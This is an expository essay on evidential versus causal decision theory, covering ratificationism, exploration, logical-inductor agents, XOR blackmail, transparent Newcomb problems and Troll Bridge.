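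Sobel works through Jeffrey's example of a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in negative years in prison. If both prisoners confess, each gets −4, and if both stay silent, each gets −1. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets 0 and the other gets −10. Each prisoner regards their own choice as strong evidence of the other's, so plain EDT recommends silence. But a prisoner who has decided to stay silent is nearly sure that the other will too, and so expects to do better by confessing, which would give 0 instead of −1. The decision to stay silent therefore fails the test. A prisoner who has decided to confess expects −4 from confessing and −10 from silence, so that decision passes, and ratificationism agrees with CDT.

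The philosopher Bas van Fraassen found an exception that turned Jeffrey against the idea. Suppose that whatever makes one prisoner slip would probably make the other slip in the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess but ends up silent then has evidence that the other is silent too, and expects −1 instead of −4. Only silence now passes the test. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that introspection cannot help here because the slips do not come from the prisoner's beliefs and desires, so knowing about these cannot screen off the slips. In Demski's terms, the cause of the slips is another parent of A.

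Sobel doubts that the exception is realistic, since nobody expects two prisoners to have strokes at the same moment. But it is ordinary for computer programs. If two copies of an agent explore using the same sequence of pseudorandom numbers, they will explore in the same rounds and take the same actions.

Eells and a co-author replied that an agent has little use for decision theory if it thinks its act will match the outcome however it deliberates. Armendt answered that this would require an extreme correlation between slips. With a weaker correlation, deliberation still makes a difference, and EDT can still recommend the wrong act.

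### Whether agents know themselves well enough

The standard reply to the tickle defence is that agents may lack the self-knowledge it assumes. David Lewis granted that a fully rational and self-aware agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Paul Horwich's objection that even an agent that knows its beliefs and desires may not know how they produce its choice. For instance, it may doubt that it maximises expected utility. Its choice could then still be evidence about the prediction.

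This objection is weaker for some programs than for people. An ε-greedy program can store its estimates and exploration rate as numbers and calculate its exact policy from them. A person facing Newcomb's problem has no such record.

Huttegger defends a version in which the agent acquires self-knowledge by deliberating. In Skyrms's model, described earlier, deliberation can stop close to one-boxing, where the two actions look equally good. Huttegger changes one assumption so that the agent keeps learning about itself even then. The evidence then becomes worth a little less than $1,000, so two-boxing looks better. The agent may lean towards one-boxing for a while, but it eventually becomes certain that it will two-box.

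Huttegger accepts that the two theories can still disagree if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can find out by deliberating. On Huttegger's account, such an agent does not regard its choice as the product of its own reasons alone. That may be true, but many people understand Newcomb's problem in this way, imagining a predictor that understands them better than they understand themselves.

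### The same policies, but perhaps different choices

The theorem shows that both theories allow the same set of policies, but if the set contains several, the two agents may still choose differently. Sobel's Popcorn Problem is an example. A cinemagoer who wants popcorn is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. They also believe that the screen flashes a subliminal message whenever there is popcorn, and that only this message would make them go to buy some. Going would therefore be a sign that there is popcorn.

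A cinemagoer is nearly sure that there is popcorn if they know that they will go, and nearly sure that there is none if they know that they will stay, so either choice is best for someone who knows they will make it. If A has no other parent, both policies satisfy the theorem's conditions under either theory. Sobel argues that an evidential agent would nevertheless settle on going, because going has the higher evidential value at the start and each round of reflection strengthens the belief that there is popcorn. A causal agent that acts on its initial belief stays, which Sobel considers the only sensible choice.

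An evidentialist could reply that someone who decides to go because of this calculation knows that the message was not the reason. The decision would then not be evidence that there is popcorn.

### Replacing exploration with limits

An agent that acts at random merely to keep its conditional probabilities defined will sometimes choose a worse action. Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* offers an alternative. It considers the choice between banknotes described earlier, where an agent certain to take the $5 has no defined value for taking the $10. Taylor's agent finds conditional probabilities by consulting an oracle, an idealised device that compares a conditional probability with a given threshold. This is difficult because the agent's action depends on the oracle's answers, which are therefore partly about themselves.

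Taylor's solution has three steps:

1. Consider only probability distributions over oracles in which every possible oracle has some chance of occurring. Among these, the agent takes each note at least occasionally, so both conditional values are defined and correct.
2. Take a sequence of such distributions in which some of the chances shrink towards zero.
3. At the limit, accept only answers that the sequence approaches.

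Taylor proves that there is always a distribution that answers questions about itself correctly in this sense. In the banknote problem, every distribution in the sequence favours the $10 note, so the agent takes the $10 with certainty and never explores. Taylor compares this with trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which allows only strategies that would still make sense if players made mistakes with a tiny probability. An agent with more than two actions can choose through a chain of two-way decisions, but this sometimes fails, according to a correction to the post.

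Hyperreal numbers can also express this idea. They include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If an agent gives an action an infinitesimal probability δ, and gives the action together with a full box the probability 0.3δ, the chance of a full box given the action is 0.3δ / δ = 0.3. Demski used infinitesimal probabilities to remove exploration from the theorem, since step 2 only requires P(a | d) to be greater than zero. Taylor's existence proof also shows that the self-knowledge assumption is not empty, because at least one policy can survive the agent's knowing it.

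The limit depends on how the agent thinks the unlikely action would come about. Demski and Garrabrant's agent would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it would still expect a bad outcome from going right however small the probability of doing so became. This cannot happen in the theorem's network because D is A's only parent, so an unlikely action is not evidence of damage.

Limits also cannot replace exploration as a way of learning. In one of Demski's examples, doors of a certain shade of red might hide monsters that would destroy the universe, and the only way to find out is to open one. An agent that explores will eventually open such a door, while one that uses limits can refuse forever but will then never learn whether the doors were safe. The banknote problem is different because the agent already knows what each note is worth.

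### Two copies of one agent

Without exploration, the argument depends more on the assumption that A has no parent except D. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, calls this the hardest of the remaining assumptions to accept. Taylor objects to it with a case in which two copies of a deterministic agent, far apart but given the same information, each choose an action. Neither copy knows what it will do until it has finished its calculation, but each is sure that the other will choose the same action. Knowing its own probabilities does not help, because even an agent that gives each action a probability of 1/2 will regard the two choices as perfectly correlated.

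If the copies play the prisoner's dilemma with Jeffrey's payoffs, an evidential copy compares −1 for silence with −4 for confessing and stays silent. A causal copy reasons that it cannot influence a distant machine, so it confesses.

Demski could avoid the problem by treating the other copy's action as an effect of this one's, but Taylor observes that the two actions cannot each be an effect of the other. Demski replies that the theorem concerns logical causation, not physical causation. Both actions are the output of one program, so an agent that determines what the program does also determines what its copy does. Both theories then recommend staying silent. Each copy would presumably need its own causal diagram, with its own action as the cause, because no single diagram could show each action causing the other.

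This answer changes CDT, because most causal decision theorists take causation to mean physical influence and would not accept that a person controls a distant duplicate. Demski had earlier proposed a similar general rule, under which an agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if learning about the event would change the probability it assigns to that action. If a predictor foresees even the agent's coin tosses, its prediction counts as an effect of the action under this rule, and a causal agent one-boxes. But the rule makes the two theories agree partly by definition, since it treats any correlation that remains once the agent knows its own strategy as causal.

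Demski's independent reason for the rule is that agents learn about causes by experimenting. A copy that tried both actions many times would find that its twin matched it every time, as if it were controlling the twin. A causal theorist can answer that the experiment is flawed because the twin runs the same program. Whatever picks the action in one machine also picks it in the other, so the trial lacks the independent random device that makes randomised trials informative. Demski became less confident in the approach after considering XOR blackmail, where the causes seem clear even though an agent could not discover them by experimenting.

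## What do agents built on logical inductors do?

Demski's theorem assumes that an agent knows its own strategy. An agent could instead learn its strategy if it could make good predictions about its own program. Demski also compared two agents that do this using a logical inductor, one meant to follow evidential decision theory and the other causal decision theory. They behave almost identically.

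### Probabilities as market prices

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to handle uncertainty that thinking alone can remove. For example, someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π does not know whether it is odd or even, but could find out by calculation alone.

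The probabilities can be treated as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 1/2. A separate process slowly proves theorems, which settles the bets. The traders are programs that buy and sell at each day's prices. The time they take to choose their trades can grow only polynomially with the number of days. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The prices must therefore come to reflect any pattern that an efficient program can find, or some trader could profit from it forever.

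A program's output is a mathematical fact, so the inductor can assign probabilities to what a program will do, even if that program consults the inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the error in the inductor's beliefs about its own current probabilities shrinks to zero. Their algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

The simplest agent of this kind estimates its expected utility conditional on each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains how this agent can take a $5 note instead of a $10 note. Suppose one trader owns nearly all the money in the market and bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10. This bet lowers the agent's estimate for the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The bet is then void, and the trader gets its money back and can make the same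 bet the next day. No other trader has enough money to correct the price.

A commenter points out that an inductor could avoid this particular trap by giving probability 1 to everything already proved, since each note's value is easy to prove. But the agents are meant for problems where they must learn the payoffs from experience, which requires exploring.

### Exploring without a coin

An agent that runs a fixed program with no source of randomness can still get the effect of a coin toss by predicting itself. The talk *What Would I Do* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives as its simplest example an algorithm that goes left if it thinks its chance of going left is below 1/2, and otherwise goes right. If its predictions favoured either direction, it would do the opposite, so the only stable prediction is 1/2.

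Demski's agents explore by a similar method. They use a sentence S that refers to its own price: S is true on a given day if and only if the inductor's price for S that day is below ε. The agent explores on the days when S is true. Suppose ε is 0.01, or 1 cent:

- If the price stayed at 3 cents, S would be false every day. A trader could sell shares at 3 cents and never have to pay out.
- If the price stayed at half a cent, S would be true every day. A trader could buy shares at half a cent and collect $1 for each.

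Either price would allow unlimited profits, so the price must approach 1 cent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this, and explain that the price ends up so close to 1 cent that traders cannot tell which side it is on. The proof requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot switch abruptly between buying and selling at exactly 1 cent.

To an efficient program, S therefore looks like a coin flip that lands heads 1% of the time. If a program could reliably predict the exploration days better than this, a trader could use it to make unlimited profits. But a predictor with enough computing power to calculate the price precisely can tell whether S is true. The exploration days also need not be spread out like the heads of a real coin. The theory guarantees only that their share of all days keeps returning arbitrarily close to 1%, so they could come in long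 clusters that no efficient program can anticipate.

When the agent explores, it takes whichever action it least expects to take given that it is exploring. With two actions, this works like a fair coin, so the agent gives each action a probability of at least about ε/2.

*What Would I Do* explains that shrinking ε over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, is not safe on any fixed, easily computed schedule. Suppose ε is 1/n on day n, and a rich trader wants to prevent exploration on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It can do this by keeping the price of S just above ε on those days. S is then false, so the trader loses about 1/n dollars on each share it holds. But 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, so a trader that needs only a fixed number of shares each time can do this forever. If ε stays at 0.01, each such day costs the trader a cent per share, and it eventually runs out of money.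 A more complicated method makes exploration ever rarer but still explores infinitely often on every set of days that an efficient program can pick out.

### The two agents

The agents are LIEDT (logical inductor evidential decision theory) and LICDT (logical inductor causal decision theory). They explore on the same kind of signal and differ only in how they value an action a on other days:

- LIEDT takes the action with the highest E[U | A=a].
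- LICDT takes the action with the highest E[U | A=a, explore].

LICDT values an action by the inductor's expected utility conditional on the agent exploring and taking that action. This is the exploration-only estimate, and it uses no causal diagram or do-operator.

LIEDT resembles a learner that estimates payoffs from all rounds, because it doesn't restrict its estimates to exploration rounds. But instead of averaging past payoffs, the inductor can use any pattern that an efficient program could find, including how payoffs depend on the agent's current probability of taking each action.

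### Newcomb's problem against an equal

In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses the agent's own inductor. Let p be the probability that the inductor gives to one-boxing on a particular day. The predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p, so the box holds 10p on average. The transparent box holds 1, which the payoffs treat as a cost of one-boxing:

- one-boxing: U = 10p − 1
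- two-boxing: U = 10p

LIEDT is supposed to be the evidential agent, but it converges to two-boxing:

1. The probability p is one of the inductor's own current probabilities, so the inductor learns its value almost exactly.
2. Exploration keeps the probability of each action at about ε/2 or higher. Learning which action the agent took can therefore multiply any remaining doubt about p by at most about 2/ε. That doubt shrinks to zero over time, and it still does so after multiplication by a fixed number.
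3. The inductor's expected payoff therefore approaches 10p − 1 given one-boxing and 10p given two-boxing.
4. Once both estimates are within 1/2 of these values, two-boxing has the higher estimate for every p. From then on, the agent two-boxes whenever it is not exploring.

With ε = 0.01, p falls to about 0.005 and the agent earns about 0.045 per round. It would have earned about 8.95 per round by one-boxing whenever it wasn't exploring.

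LICDT two-boxes for the same reason, since exploring does not change p. LIEDT's knowledge of p screens off its action from the prediction, as self-knowledge does in Demski's theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its strategy, whereas LIEDT learns it.

Against a similar predictor, the ε-greedy learner with all-rounds estimates could keep one-boxing in about 99% of rounds, because its average for two-boxing mixed payoffs from exploration with payoffs from rounds where two-boxing was its greedy choice. LIEDT can't keep making this mistake. Suppose p is 0.995, so two-boxing pays 9.95, but the inductor's estimate for two-boxing is only 8. A trader could buy conditional contracts on the payoff of two-boxing and would profit each time the agent explored two-boxing. Such trades correct the underestimate, which had been raising the agent's earnings.

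*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same loss in the prisoner's dilemma. An opponent with about as much computing power as the agent tries to imitate it, but cannot predict when the agent will occasionally defect as an experiment. The agent scores higher in those rounds, so it learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to defect too.

### Stronger and weaker predictors

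Now suppose the predictor knows which action the agent will take, even on exploration days. One-boxing then gives U = 10 − 1 = 9 and two-boxing gives U = 0, whether or not the agent is exploring. LIEDT and LICDT therefore both one-box, as the value learners did against such a predictor. LICDT departs from CDT here because it learns what its actions cause from experiments that the predictor foresees. For a similar reason, it pays the blackmailer in XOR blackmail, a problem in which CDT is supposed to do better than EDT.

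The evidential and causal agents also agree in intermediate cases. Suppose the predictor knows the actual action in a share w of rounds, nobody can tell which rounds these are, and it uses p in the rest. One-boxing then adds 10w to the expected contents of the opaque box and costs 1, so both agents one-box if w is above 0.1 and two-box if it is below. With Newcomb's original amounts, the threshold is 0.001.

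The predictor can also be weaker than the agent, as in the problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) considers a version with a million dollars at stake. The predictor can learn the agent's habits but cannot foresee its rare exploration, so the agent again learns to two-box and gets only $1,000 per round. Extra computing power can thus leave the agent with less money, because exploration the predictor cannot foresee does not show the agent the benefit of reliably one-boxing.

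### When should the two agents agree?

The agents can assign different values to an action only if they sometimes take it by choice as well as to explore, and its reward when chosen differs from its reward when explored.

Suppose going left gives a reward of 10 if the agent chose it deliberately and 0 if it was exploring, while going right always gives 5. LICDT expects 0 from going left, so it goes right. If LIEDT has settled on going left, it expects about 9.95 from it and keeps doing so, because with ε = 0.01 only about 0.5% of its left turns are exploratory. Demski excludes environments like this one, where the reward depends on why the agent acted, because they could be set up to punish any decision theory.

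Demski calls a decision problem fair if each action has the same long-run expected payoff for any two agents with the same long-run action probabilities. That payoff must also be the same whether or not the agent was exploring. Both of Demski's versions of Newcomb's problem are fair in this sense. Demski does not think the definition is particularly good, partly because it uses the inductor's own estimates of the action probabilities.

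A fair problem is continuous if small changes in the action probabilities cause only small changes in the payoffs. Continuous fair problems have equilibria, which are the same as ratifiable policies. If either agent settles on a policy in such a problem, that policy is an equilibrium, and the equilibria are the same for both agents.

These agents can reach mixed equilibria without a special mechanism. In Death in Damascus, suppose Death uses the agent's inductor and goes to each city with the probability that the inductor gives to finding the agent there. If the inductor gives probability p to the agent staying in Damascus, staying is worth 10 × (1 − p) and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 10p. Both agents therefore stay exactly when p is below 1/2, apart from exploration and small errors. This is the left-or-right algorithm, so p converges to 1/2, the policy that an ε-greedy agent cannot reach.

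Even so, sharing equilibria does not guarantee that LIEDT and LICDT will behave the same way. Either agent might never settle, or they might settle on different equilibria. Suppose the payoff is the probability the inductor gave to the action the agent took, which rewards being predictable. Always going left and always going right are then both equilibria. Which one an agent reaches can depend on the inductor's early prices, so two agents could reach different ones even if they used the same formula.

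Demski therefore conjectured that in any continuous, "deterministically fair" problem, LIEDT and LICDT can converge to the same set of strategies across all possible logical inductors. A problem is deterministically fair if the payoff depends only on the action and on the probabilities the agent's own inductor gave to each action. Demski could not prove the conjecture, but would not have been surprised if the proof were fairly easy.

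Demski did prove a much simpler theorem. If the payoff depends only on the action, stays the same over time, and differs between actions, LIEDT and LICDT converge to the same behaviour. Exploration ensures that the inductor keeps learning about every action, so its estimates eventually rank them correctly. Both agents then take the best action except when exploring. The theorem covers the choice between banknotes. It also covers Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows the actual action, where the payoffs are 9 and 0. It doesn't cover a predictor that uses p, but a direct calculation shows that the agents behave the same way there too.

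### Later proposals

Most of the later work tries to replace these agents. In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski argues that exploration shows these agents only what happens when they take an action unpredictably, but in Newcomb's problem they need to know what happens when they take it predictably. Making the exploration predictable to everyone would create two new problems. The agent would also foresee it, so it would again have unreliable estimates for the actions it knew it would not take. And in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates encourages the other player to defect.

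Demski suggests solving the second problem by exploring whole policies, such as NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. An opponent that recognises NicerBot has a reason to cooperate with it, but LIEDT and LICDT defect anyway, because a single action doesn't change the estimate that NicerBot responds to. A shrewder player might also defect until the agent tried a policy even more generous than NicerBot.

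For the first problem, the agent could use prices from a much earlier day to choose a policy, then use today's prices to carry it out. A predictor with more time than the early inductor had can foresee the choice, though the early inductor can't. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) also recommends exploring with an early stage of the inductor, because ordinary exploration fails when the predictor can't tell that the agent is exploring. It is hard to decide how early this stage should be, because it has to be early enough for others to predict and late enough to make sensible choices, and Demski has no precise account of "sensible".

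Asymptotic decision theory does not use exploration. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models, and each model takes a strategy and returns a payoff. The agent discards models that wrongly predict the agent's income, picks the remaining model that predicts the highest payoff, and follows the strategy that does best in that model. In the correct model of Newcomb's problem, choosing the strategy "always one-box" also changes the prediction, so the agent one-boxes even against a weak predictor.

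This method's optimism works only for a finite list of models. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, but for every number n there is a model in which it gives n shocks and then pays out forever. However many shocks the agent has had, some model still predicts that the next press will pay out, so the agent never stops pressing.

The original paper on the theory also claimed that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives a counterexample. A predictor forecasts which of two boxes this particular agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other one. One box is also shiny, which is worth $10 to the agent. The agent ends up taking each box about half the time and earns about $5 per round, although always taking the plain box would earn about $500.

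The theory's original definition of fairness counts this problem as fair, because any two agents that take the same box on the same day get the same payoff. Demski's definition excludes it, since another agent that took each box equally often, but on different days, would earn about $500. The improved writeup proposes instead that the agent should not regret its choice, then shows that this condition is also inadequate.

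Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent can carry out every relevant computation, which is impossible when its environment contains a predictor of the agent. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of decision-making without that assumption.

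## In which problems does random choice fail to give causal estimates?

LICDT values actions by what happens when it explores, and it pays the blackmailer in XOR blackmail, where causal decision theory correctly refuses. Its exploration is still random in this problem, but a blackmailer who can foresee that exploration controls which rounds the agent learns from.

### XOR blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that trades on the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the AI's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher then sends the message if there is a scandal or the AI would pay, but not both. The message explains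 all this and asks for the money. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) retells the story with termites in a house and calls the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

An evidential agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on the scandal. An AI that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that would refuse.

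Demski uses smaller numbers. The disaster has a probability of 0.01 and costs 2, and the blackmailer asks for 1. The average payoffs per round are:

- always paying: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−2) = −1.01
- always refusing: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02

Now suppose an agent faces this problem many times and explores. In an exploration round, a fair coin determines how the agent will respond if a letter comes, and the blackmailer foresees the coin. In 1,000 exploration rounds, the expected record is:

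| Coin's pick | Disaster | Letter | Payoff | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | no | yes | −1 | 495 |
| pay | yes | no | −2 | 5 |
| refuse | no | no | 0 | 495 |
| refuse | yes | yes | −2 | 5 |

The agent makes a decision only when a letter comes. In those 500 rounds, paying always gave −1 and refusing always gave −2, so LICDT learns to pay. LIEDT also pays, so both agents give the evidential answer.

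This problem breaks the assumption that nothing important can foresee the coin's pick. The blackmailer has no influence on the disaster, and over all 1,000 rounds the coin and the disaster are unrelated. But the blackmailer foresees the pick and uses it to decide when to write, so among the rounds with a letter, the pick reveals whether there was a disaster. Similarly, two fair coins are independent, but someone who hears only about the tosses in which they differ can always work out one from the other.

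The full table gives the right answer. The average is −1.01 over all 500 rounds in which the coin picked "pay" and −0.02 over the 500 in which it picked "refuse". To use these averages, the agent would have to explore over policies, tossing the coin before it knew whether a letter was coming and recording the toss even in rounds without a letter.

Random choice gives causal estimates if the blackmailer can foresee the agent's settled choice but not the result of the coin. If the settled choice is to pay, letters come only when there is no disaster, so when the agent explores, paying yields −1 and refusing yields 0. If the settled choice is to refuse, letters come only when there is a disaster, so paying yields −3 and refusing yields −2. Refusing is better by 1 in both cases, which is the causal answer.

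If the blackmailer predicts the coin imperfectly, the blackmail works on an exploring agent only when the predictions are more than about 99% accurate. At 99% accuracy, half of the letters that the agent refuses because of the coin come from a disaster and half from a mistaken prediction, since each has a 1% chance. Refusing therefore costs 1 on average, and paying costs very slightly more. In Newcomb's original problem, by contrast, an accuracy of 50.05% is enough to make one-boxing look better.

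### Why textbook CDT refuses

A causal agent does better because it starts with a causal diagram. Demski (2017), in *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, draws one with five variables. A′ is the mathematical fact of what the agent does if it sees the letter, and A is what it actually does:

- A′ → Letter ← Disaster
- A′ → A ← Letter
- A → U ← Disaster

The letter comes if either A′ = "pay" or the disaster occurs, but not both. If the letter comes, A equals A′. Otherwise, the agent pays nothing.

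A causal agent that has received the letter assigns some probability q to the disaster having happened. When it considers paying, it deletes the arrows into A, so q stays the same. Refusing is worth −2q and paying is worth −2q − 1, so it refuses whatever q is. An evidential agent keeps the arrows, so its payment would be evidence that A′ is "pay" and, since the letter came, that there was no disaster.

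Knowing its own policy doesn't help the evidential agent. It may know that it pays with a probability of exactly 1%, but only the blackmailer knows how the coin will land this time. Demski's theorem assumes that the policy is the only variable with an arrow to the action, but here the coin's result influences both the action and the letter. *Functional Decision Theory* makes the same point against the tickle defence and ratification, arguing that an evidential agent pays even if it knows that it is going to pay.

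Demski had some difficulty drawing the diagram because the letter seemed to be both a cause and an effect of the action. Adding A′ as a separate variable solved this. A commenter pointed out that the agent's earlier state, which the blackmailer examined, could take the place of A′, and Demski agreed that the structure is the same either way.

LICDT has no diagram, and its record looks just as it would if paying prevented disasters, because after a letter a disaster has always come when it refused and never when it paid. An evidentialist may think that paying is right anyway, since an agent that holds the letter loses 1 if it pays and 2 if it refuses. But even an evidential agent would commit to refusing before any letter came, if it could, because its expected payoff would be −0.02 rather than −1.01.

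### Boxes the agent can see into

Exploration can also fail because the agent never gets to try an action in the situation where it matters. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski describes a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box holds $100. A perfect predictor simulates the agent facing a large box that holds $1,000. The real agent finds the large box full if the simulated agent takes only that box, and empty otherwise.

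Causal and evidential decision theory each recommend taking both boxes when the agent can see that the large one is full, since $1,100 is more than $1,000. So neither kind of agent ever sees a full box, as *Functional Decision Theory* points out about the same problem with larger sums.

An exploring agent cannot find out what two-boxing pays when the large box is full, because the predictor foresees when the coin will pick two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent therefore takes only the large box whenever it sees it full, and the exploration-only estimate for two-boxing at a full box remains 0/0 however long the agent explores. The argument for exploration requires a coin that can pick every action, but at a full box the coin can pick two-boxing only in the predictor's simulation.

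What the agent does then depends on beliefs that no evidence can correct. Demski describes two agents built on logical inductors, both of which explore pseudorandomly. In one, a rich trader bets that two-boxing at a full box would be a catastrophe, so the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000 each time. In the other, a rich trader bets that it would be wonderful, so the agent two-boxes in the simulation and sees a full box only on the rare days when it is about to explore one-boxing. Neither trader ever loses the bet. Both agents also become certain that they one-box whenever they see a full box, although the second would nearly always two-box.

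As with the blackmail, the missing information is elsewhere in the record. An agent can work out from its own program what it would have done if it had seen a full box, and it can see that the large box was empty on every day when it would have taken both. Comparing the two policies shows that one-boxing earns $1,000 and two-boxing earns $100. Demski thinks agents could learn from such facts, but had not found an algorithm that does this. Alternatively, the agent could allow for the possibility that it is the simulation. Seeing a full box would then no longer make it certain of its own action, or even that the box is full.

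The same problem arises in Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day, but does so only if sure that the agent will pay. If the researcher also foresees how the agent's coin will land, the agent never refuses after a release, so it cannot learn through exploration what refusing would cost.

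### Never doing what one is sure to do

Some agents explore without randomizing. If such an agent's probability for an action rises above 1 − ε, it does something else. This rule keeps every action possible and makes the agent hard to predict, at least for anyone who knows no more than the agent does.

With transparent boxes, the rule costs the agent the prize:

1. The agent sees a full box only when it is going to one-box, so every full box adds to its record of one-boxing.
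2. Its probability of one-boxing at a full box therefore rises towards 1.
3. When this probability passes 1 − ε, the rule makes the agent two-box.
4. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. With no more full boxes, nothing ever lowers the probability again.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and, after n full boxes, the agent estimates its chance of one-boxing in the next round as (n + 1)/(n + 2), a standard estimate for someone who starts with no opinion. The estimate passes 99% after 99 full boxes, and from then on the agent gets $100 a round instead of $1,000. Demski had expected such agents to two-box for the extra $100, but this one two-boxes because its estimated chance of two-boxing has fallen below 1%.

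In Counterfactual Blackmail, the same mechanism saves the agent money. After enough payments, the agent is nearly certain that it will pay, so the rule makes it refuse, and the researcher stops releasing the virus.

The rule also mostly protects the agent from XOR blackmail. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent's probability of paying, given a letter, is the share of past letters that it paid. Paying looks better than refusing, so the agent pays while this share is below 90%. Above 90%, the rule makes it refuse, and letters then come only with disasters, about once in 100 rounds. Refusing one of those letters pushes the share back below 90%, and after about nine more payments the agent refuses again.

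Over time the agent pays nine letters for every one it refuses, or about one payment every 12 rounds. It loses about 0.10 per round, compared with 1.01 for an agent that always pays. The agent pays less when the disaster is rarer. But it refuses for a bad reason. It still believes paying is better, and refuses only because it is too confident that it will pay.

### Accidents and deliberate acts

In the cases so far, the predictor foresees the random device, but random choice can also mislead when people can tell afterwards that an act was an accident. In a comment on Demski's post, Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the result of an action often depends on why the agent took it. His example is a would-be security guard whose random thefts go unpunished. Similarly, a partner would probably forgive a betrayal that came only from the agent's exploration step, so exploring makes betrayal look better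 than it would be if the agent chose it deliberately.

For example, suppose two partners each earn 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other gets nothing. The partner forgives accidents, but responds to a deliberate defection by defecting from then on. Over three rounds, the agent earns:

- cooperating throughout: 2 + 2 + 2 = 6
- defecting once by accident: 3 + 2 + 2 = 7
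- defecting on purpose: 3 + 1 + 1 = 5

The exploration-only estimates are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, so the agent starts to defect on purpose and gets 5. The estimate of 7 is accurate only for defecting through random exploration. The argument for exploration assumed that the same action in the same state yields the same utility whether the agent explores or chooses deliberately, which is false here.

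Kokotajlo wonders whether treating conditional probabilities as basic would help, since they would then be defined even for actions the agent never takes. Demski replies that this helps somewhat, but only if the agent already knows a good deal about how its situation works. An agent that has to learn how its situation works must sometimes actually explore.

A less damaging problem is that exploration can itself be costly. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a version of the cosmic ray case in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100, and a ray that reverses its choice also costs it $1,000 for a medical check-up. An evidential agent that is nearly sure it will take the $1 does so, because taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck.

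Now suppose that a fair coin replaces the ray and picks the note in 1% of rounds, and that every exploration round requires the check-up. An agent that has settled on the $1 then has an all-rounds estimate of about −$4 for the $1 and −$900 for the $100, so it keeps choosing the $1. Its exploration-only estimates are −$999 and −$900. Both are far too low, but the $99 difference between them is correct, because a cost of exploring that is the same for every action cancels out in the comparison. The forgiving partner misleads the agent because only one of the two actions gets special treatment.

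### Troll Bridge

An environment can also penalize exploring one particular action. In the simplest form of the Troll Bridge problem, which the essay *Musings on Exploration* describes, an agent can stay where it is and get 0.5, or cross a bridge and get 1. But if the agent crosses because of its exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

An agent that bases its estimates only on exploration rounds never crosses by choice, like LICDT in the example where going left was rewarded only if the agent chose it deliberately. An agent that bases its estimates on all rounds keeps crossing if it starts out crossing. If it starts out staying, the explosions reinforce its estimate that staying is better.

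*Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a harder version for agents that reason logically. Staying is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 10 and crossing as the bridge explodes is worth −10. The agent occasionally tosses a coin to decide, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected payoff. It fully believes anything it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the coin, or if the agent's logic is inconsistent, which the agent can never completely rule out.

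The argument uses Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing gives −10.
2. The agent can also prove that staying gives 0, so it would not cross on the merits.
3. If it crosses anyway, either the coin made it cross or its logic is inconsistent.
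4. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does give −10.
5. A proof that crossing gives −10 would therefore make this true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing gives −10.

So the agent doesn't cross, even if an explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point. An agent built on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 points each time, and then stop when it finds this proof. This is worse than the simple version, in which the agent is right to avoid an action that hurt it every time.

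A commenter finds the reasoning reasonable, since an agent that crossed despite the proof really would have something wrong with it. The reply is that a chess player can't judge a move by assuming that only a madman would play it. The player has to work out what the move leads to first, or they might avoid a good move merely because they usually avoid it.

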